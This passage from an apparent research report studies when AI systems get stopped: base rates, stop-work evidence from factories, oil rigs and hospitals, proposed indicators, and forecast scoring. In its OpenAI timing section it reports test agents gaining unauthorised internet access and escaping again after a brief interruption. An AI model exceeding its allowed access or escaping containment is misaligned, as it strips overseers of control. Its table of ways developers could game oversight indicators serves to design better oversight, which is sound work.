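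Executives and agency heads made most of the decisions to end AI systems, usually for reasons that outsiders had raised. The influence of staff is the hardest to assess. Employee protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven, but when an employee quietly talks a manager out of a project, there is no record for researchers to find.

Customers can press for a system to continue or to stop. The client in the lease project kept a system going against a practitioner's advice. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a business partner, triggered the fastest stop in the table, though it isn't clear that Jassy expected export controls to follow.

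Lutnick also had no revenue to lose when he took the models offline under the Fable order, whereas Amodei did. Having no revenue at stake makes a regulator more willing than the company selling a system to stop it, whether the system is dangerous or harmless. Surveying Anthropic's staff beforehand about whether they would halt an unsafe model would not have helped a forecaster predict this stop, because none of them made the decision.

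### Why public cases exaggerate outside pressure

There is a public record when a newspaper or a court helps to end a system, but usually not when a team drops a project after a bad meeting.

Suppose organisations end 100 AI systems, 20 under outside pressure and 80 quietly (these numbers are invented). If the public learns about 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, the record will contain 18 endings under outside pressure and four quiet ones. Outside pressure will then seem to explain 82% of endings, when it explains 20%.

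The two halves of Chappidi and Singh's study suggest that the distortion is large. Law and regulation played a part in about 40% of the repository cases but in only one or two of the 12 surveyed projects. Johnson and colleagues add to it by choosing cases that are well documented in public, which is reasonable for studying how campaigns unfold but not for counting who ends systems.

Most of the quiet cancellations probably weren't made out of caution, though. Three of the 12 surveyed projects (25%) involved an ethical concern, but with so few projects the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

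### What base rate the cases support

Most of these collections can't provide a base rate. Redden and colleagues counted 61 endings but couldn't say how many systems governments were using, because few governments publish a register. The figure of 24 successes among 40 campaigns depends on which campaigns the researchers picked. Including the 23 projects they considered suitable, the surveyed practitioners described 40 projects, of which 12 were abandoned. But the survey asked for abandoned projects, so 30% isn't a base rate either.

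The incident repository has 2,109 entries in total, so we can calculate rates from it. The 91 abandonments are 4.3% of the entries, and all 143 entries with a word such as "suspension" are 6.8%. Perez's figure of about 20% is higher partly because he counted temporary stops, and perhaps also because he had every incident classified instead of searching a catalogue's notes for keywords. For a deployed system that has already caused a publicly reported incident, reasonable starting estimates are therefore a 4% chance that its owner will give it up for good and a 20% chance that somebody will stop it at least temporarily.

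Neither figure applies to a frontier model that looks dangerous before release. There is only one recorded government order against a frontier model in the United States. It shows that such a stop can happen within a day, but one case is too few to estimate how often to expect one.

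## Indicators that would predict stopping better

Some factories, oil rigs and hospitals expect ordinary staff to halt work, or to challenge a superior, when something looks dangerous. Having the right to do this is a poor predictor of whether people do it. What happens to them afterwards and whether they have another way to finish the job seem to matter more. Outsiders could check both at an AI company.

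### Workers who can stop the line

Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the carmaker's account of its system. A worker who notices a problem pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights a lamp to call a supervisor. The line stops when it reaches the end of the current job, and the supervisor helps fix the problem.

Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The Toyota figure is uncertain, since Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing* gives 5,000 pulls a day for the same plant. But even with the lower figure, Ford's plant can't plausibly have had so few problems that they explain the whole gap.

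Jeffrey Liker, who co-wrote a book on Toyota's culture, gave a fuller explanation in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, later updated). Ford had trained team leaders to respond when someone pulled the cord. Its finance department then compared the plant with one that had no such leaders, and said it would eliminate the role unless its value was proven. Liker thinks old mistrust between workers and managers ultimately undermined the effort. This is one person's reading, but it suggests an outsider should ask who responds when someone halts work and whether that person's job is secure.

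### Oil rigs and water pipes

Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, BP and Transocean had stop-work programmes that let any employee call a halt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that having such a programme doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. One reason is that workers may not recognise a major hazard. Most of the rig's front-line workers said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors were less sure, and one said "they don't know what they don't know."

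Fear can also keep people from stopping unsafe work. In 2012 an explosion during welding killed three people on a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal investigators found that contractors hadn't stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. All 24 people on the platform worked for contractors. AI companies also use outside testers, who may be easier to replace than employees.

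The American offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility and authority" to stop work when danger is imminent. The board objected that a worker can then be criticized for stopping and blamed for not stopping. In Norway, elected safety representatives may halt dangerous work and aren't liable for the losses. A management appointee decides when work resumes in the United States, while a public authority decides in Britain and Norway. The board thinks the European rules are better, which seems right, though it compared only the rules and not how often workers stopped work under them.

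Stopping can also be routine. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study in which a researcher went out with six repair crews at a water company. A crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. The crews usually handed the job to another crew with better equipment or more people, and they didn't regard stopping as brave or even as a safety decision.

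Many of these stops had little to do with danger. Crews also handed over jobs that would outlast their shift or cut off customers' water at dinner time. The researcher saw a safety checklist lead to a stop only once, because crews thought the next crew would face the same conditions. Crews carried on if a job was urgent and no other crew was free. This is the closest situation to that of an AI company in a race, where stopping means that a rival finishes first.

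*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) draws on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It too concludes that stopping depends on the surrounding conditions as well as on each worker's willingness.

There is little evidence that stop-work rights prevent accidents. According to Havinga and colleagues, many such policies require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, but efforts to encourage stopping have had limited success. They add that training crews to communicate and assert themselves hasn't been found to make aviation safer. The hospital evidence is a little more encouraging. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, includes two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training. Toyota, whose workers could pull a cord to stop the assembly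 line, made famously reliable cars, but it differed from its rivals in many other ways too.

### Challenging a senior doctor

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) put 59 Canadian students in a simulated emergency. As the patient's oxygen level fell, an actor playing a senior doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube, brushed off questions, and told most of the students that he was responsible for the outcome. All the students realised something was wrong. Thirty-eight (64%) challenged him directly, and the other 21 only asked questions, made suggestions or read out the oxygen level.

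A week earlier, about half of the students had written about how obedience can lead to medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. This made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that writing down an intention will make people act on it.

Circumstances mattered more, at least for the 40 respiratory therapy students. When an actor playing the patient's distressed sister was in the room, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor, compared with 6 of 20 when she wasn't. The researchers had expected her to distract the students and make a challenge less likely. Perhaps it is harder to stay quiet in front of someone who will suffer from the mistake. If so, AI staff will find it easier to stay quiet, because the people a dangerous model might harm are almost never present.

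Experienced staff may also hint at a concern instead of stating it. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes a simulation with 39 maternity staff in which the junior members mostly challenged a consultant's deliberate errors indirectly. An engineer who asks "are we sure about this alert?" may sincerely remember the question as an objection, even though the manager may not remember it.

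### Seven proposed indicators

The indicators proposed below draw on the evidence from these workplaces and from AI companies, but nobody has tested whether they predict who will stop an AI system.

| Proposed indicator | What to measure | Why it should discriminate | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named stop authority | Whether a named person on duty can halt each run without approval, and has done so for real or in a drill | Willing staff can't stop a system without the authority and the means | Name someone too junior to dare, or let a manager restart the run minutes later |
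| Time from warning to halt | Days from the first recorded warning to a lasting halt | It reflects judgement, authority and willingness together | Start the clock late, or count a brief interruption |
| Wrongly dismissed alerts | Share of dismissed alerts that outside reviewers later find valid | Some organisations explain warnings away | Make the monitors less sensitive |
| Costly early stops | Past stops that came before any public harm, and what each one cost | Less careful developers would find them too expensive | Relabel ordinary delays as safety stops |
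| Triggers that outsiders check | Whether a test result fixed in advance requires a halt, and an outsider judges whether the model reached it | Managers have less room to argue under pressure | Set the trigger too high, or hire a friendly checker |
| Cost of rewriting the trigger | Notice period, approvals, and whether the old rule still covers models in training | A developer that means to keep a rule gives up little by making it hard to change | Keep the wording and reinterpret it |
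| Protection for people who halt work | Guarantees of pay, shares and job, and what happened to those who halted work before | Fear keeps people quiet | Retaliate quietly, for example with worse assignments |

Timing and wrongly dismissed alerts look like the most promising indicators because they record what people did, but they are also the hardest for the public to obtain, since both require access to a company's logs.

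If an engineer can halt a run but their manager can restart it alone, the engineer can only delay it. An outsider could check who approves restarts and whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

Outside reviewers could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts instead of all of them. Suppose staff dismiss 1,000 alerts in three months, and reviewers recheck 100 and find that four were valid. The best estimate is then that staff wrongly dismissed about 40 alerts, or 4%, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Staff could bring this share to zero by upholding every alert, however trivial, so reviewers should also report how many alerts there were and how many staff upheld.

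Companies choose which early stops to disclose, so an auditor would need to list them from dated internal records and confirm that each one came before any public harm. The most informative stops would be those that delayed a product that was otherwise ready to sell.

A company's process for changing its stopping trigger should be slow enough to outlast the temptation to avoid stopping. If the company can change the trigger in a week, the trigger does little to restrain it in a crisis that lasts a month. A six-month notice period, with the old trigger covering every model already in training, would be a much stronger commitment. Because a notice period could also lock in a bad trigger, the company might reasonably require notice only for loosening the trigger and allow itself to tighten it at once.

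The law gives limited protection to people who halt work. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI while California's SB 53 was still a bill, explains that the state's general law protected employees who reported illegal conduct but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. SB 53 was meant to narrow that gap. But whistleblower laws mainly cover disclosures, and an engineer who shuts down a training run may not have disclosed anything. The first place to look for protection is therefore the employment contract. It should cover people who stop work in good faith and turn out to be wrong, since otherwise only those who are certain will act.

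### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI's published dates are detailed enough to try out the timing measure. The halt to the ExploitGym tests on 19 July came about 54 days after the first sighting of unauthorised internet access, around 26 May, and 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

| Days from the warning | Service offline, 5 July | Runs stopped, 19 July | New runs blocked, 20 July | Main model's training ended, 25 July |
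|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting around 26 May | 40 | 54 | 55 | 60 |
| Alert of 27 June | 8 | 22 | 23 | 28 |
| Alert of 19 July | – | 0 | 1 | 6 |

(OpenAI says it stopped the runs "shortly after" investigating the last alert, so the zero could be a one.)

Depending on the starting point, the same events can give anything from zero to 60 days, so a company that chose its own could truthfully report that it stopped on the day of the alert. The 22-day figure seems the fairest measure of how staff handled a specific warning, because the June alert concerned the evaluation that OpenAI later stopped. The 54-day figure better measures the company as a whole, since it includes the time when what one team knew had not reached the people handling incidents.

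The 5 July interruption shouldn't count as the halt, because the agents soon got out again. A sensible rule would stop timing only when the activity ends and doesn't resume before the developer has shown that it fixed the fault.

Warnings that never lead to a halt have to count too. If a company receives ten valid warnings and halts work after four of them, in one, two, three and six days, its average time to halt is three days, even though it carried on after the other six. A better figure to publish would be the share of valid warnings that led to a halt within a week, which is 40%. For OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, the equivalent is the share of the most severe alerts that led to a pause on time, excluding those that staff showed to be false.

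### Better survey questions

Surveys would still be useful, because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company, but the questions have to describe specific incidents. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) described errors and rule violations to cancer-ward staff and asked whether they would speak up. The share who said yes ranged from 45% to 96%, depending on the type of incident and its details. A general question about whether someone would speak up hides this variation.

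A detailed scenario isn't enough by itself to make a survey predict behavior well. *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* reports a survey of 314 hospital staff that included a scenario in which a consultant examines a wound without gloves or clean hands. How likely respondents said they were to speak up correlated only weakly (0.21) with how often they reported speaking up at work, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people.

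Questions for AI staff could cover past conduct, a specific trigger and the respondent's own authority:

- "In the past 12 months, did you see a test result or alert that you thought should halt a run, test or release? What did you do first, and what happened to the work?"
- "A monitor reports at 9 p.m. that an agent has reached the internet from a sealed test. After 30 minutes you can't tell whether the alert is false, and stopping would delay a launch by a week. Would you stop the test before speaking to a manager?"
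- "Could you stop that test tonight without anyone's approval? Have you ever used the control that stops it?"
- "Of the five colleagues you work with most, how many would stop it?"

The last question is there because the students in Amsterdam predicted a typical student's behaviour less badly than their own.

Answers about past conduct need checking as well. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) had a research assistant prepare to sit or walk on a plank that seemed too weak to hold them. About half of the participants who were worried said nothing (16 of 28 in one version and 25 of 51 in another). When asked shortly afterwards whether they had raised a concern, 23% of all participants in the first version and 19% in the second answered incorrectly. In the first version, those who answered incorrectly clearly tended to claim they had spoken up when they hadn't. Memories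 of events from months ago are presumably less accurate, so researchers should compare survey answers with incident logs wherever a company allows it.

Asking about authority also changes which figure matters. Suppose 400 employees answer, 80 of them saw something they thought should halt work, 30 of those 80 had the authority to halt it, and 12 of those 30 did. Only 3% of respondents halted anything, which makes the staff look timid, but 40% of those who saw a problem and had the authority did. The 40% figure suggests that giving more people authority might help, though those who already have it may be unusually willing to act.

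### Forecast questions with dates

The way to find out whether any of this works is to make forecasts before the events and score them afterwards. A usable question has to name the trigger, the act, the deadline and the person who decides what happened. For example:

"Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the company's monitors or an outside tester warn it that an AI agent has gained unauthorised internet access during a test. After the first such warning, will the company halt every run of that test within 24 hours, and keep the test halted until a retest shows the fault is fixed?"

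An auditor with access to the company's logs would answer the question by 31 July 2027, based on how the company responded to the first warning. Using the first warning prevents the company from picking its best response. If there was no such warning, the question would be void. Without an auditor, the answer would depend on what the company published, and a company that hid its failures would look better than one that disclosed them.

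The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a halt scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the company halts and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

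To compare methods, one averages their scores over the same set of questions. Suppose that ten companies each receive one such warning and two of them halt the test (all of these numbers are invented):

| Method | Forecasts | Where the two halts occurred | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% for every company | – | 0.160 |
| Pledges | 40% for the six companies with a pledge, 10% for the other four | One in each group | 0.200 |
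| Indicators | 60% for the three companies that score well, 10% for the other seven | Both among the three | 0.075 |

For the indicators, the calculation is (2 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.075. In this example, the indicators predict better than the base rate, while the pledges predict worse. The base rate has to come from earlier cases, because nobody knows beforehand that exactly two companies will halt.

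Ten cases are far too few to establish how well the indicators predict stopping. If one of the two halts had come from a company that scored badly on them, the indicators' average would have been 0.175, slightly worse than the base rate. Researchers may also be tempted to adjust the method until it fits. Seven yes-or-no indicators can combine in 128 ways, so with a handful of cases somebody could always find a combination that seems to work. It would be safer to start by counting how many of the seven a company satisfies, with equal weights, and to publish the forecasts before the outcomes are known.

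There are hardly more real cases than invented ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of 2026 describe ten partial stops, and Anthropic's training delay in the autumn makes eleven. At least six of those stem from the same series of agent escapes that summer, so they aren't independent. The record also includes the one government order, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A fair test of the indicators also needs cases where companies decided to carry on, and companies publish very few of those. The cases in this record can't serve as the test either, because the indicators are partly based on them.

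Suppose companies that score well halt after 40% of valid warnings and the others halt after 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 32 independent warnings in each group, or 64 in all. At the current rate of disclosure, collecting that many would take many years.

Drills could provide cases sooner. An auditor could send an unannounced, realistic false alert to the on-call staff of many teams and record who halted the work and how quickly. This would test whether people notice a warning, take it seriously and have the means to act. It would be much weaker evidence of whether they would give up a launch, because staff who suspect a drill know they will be able to resume their run.
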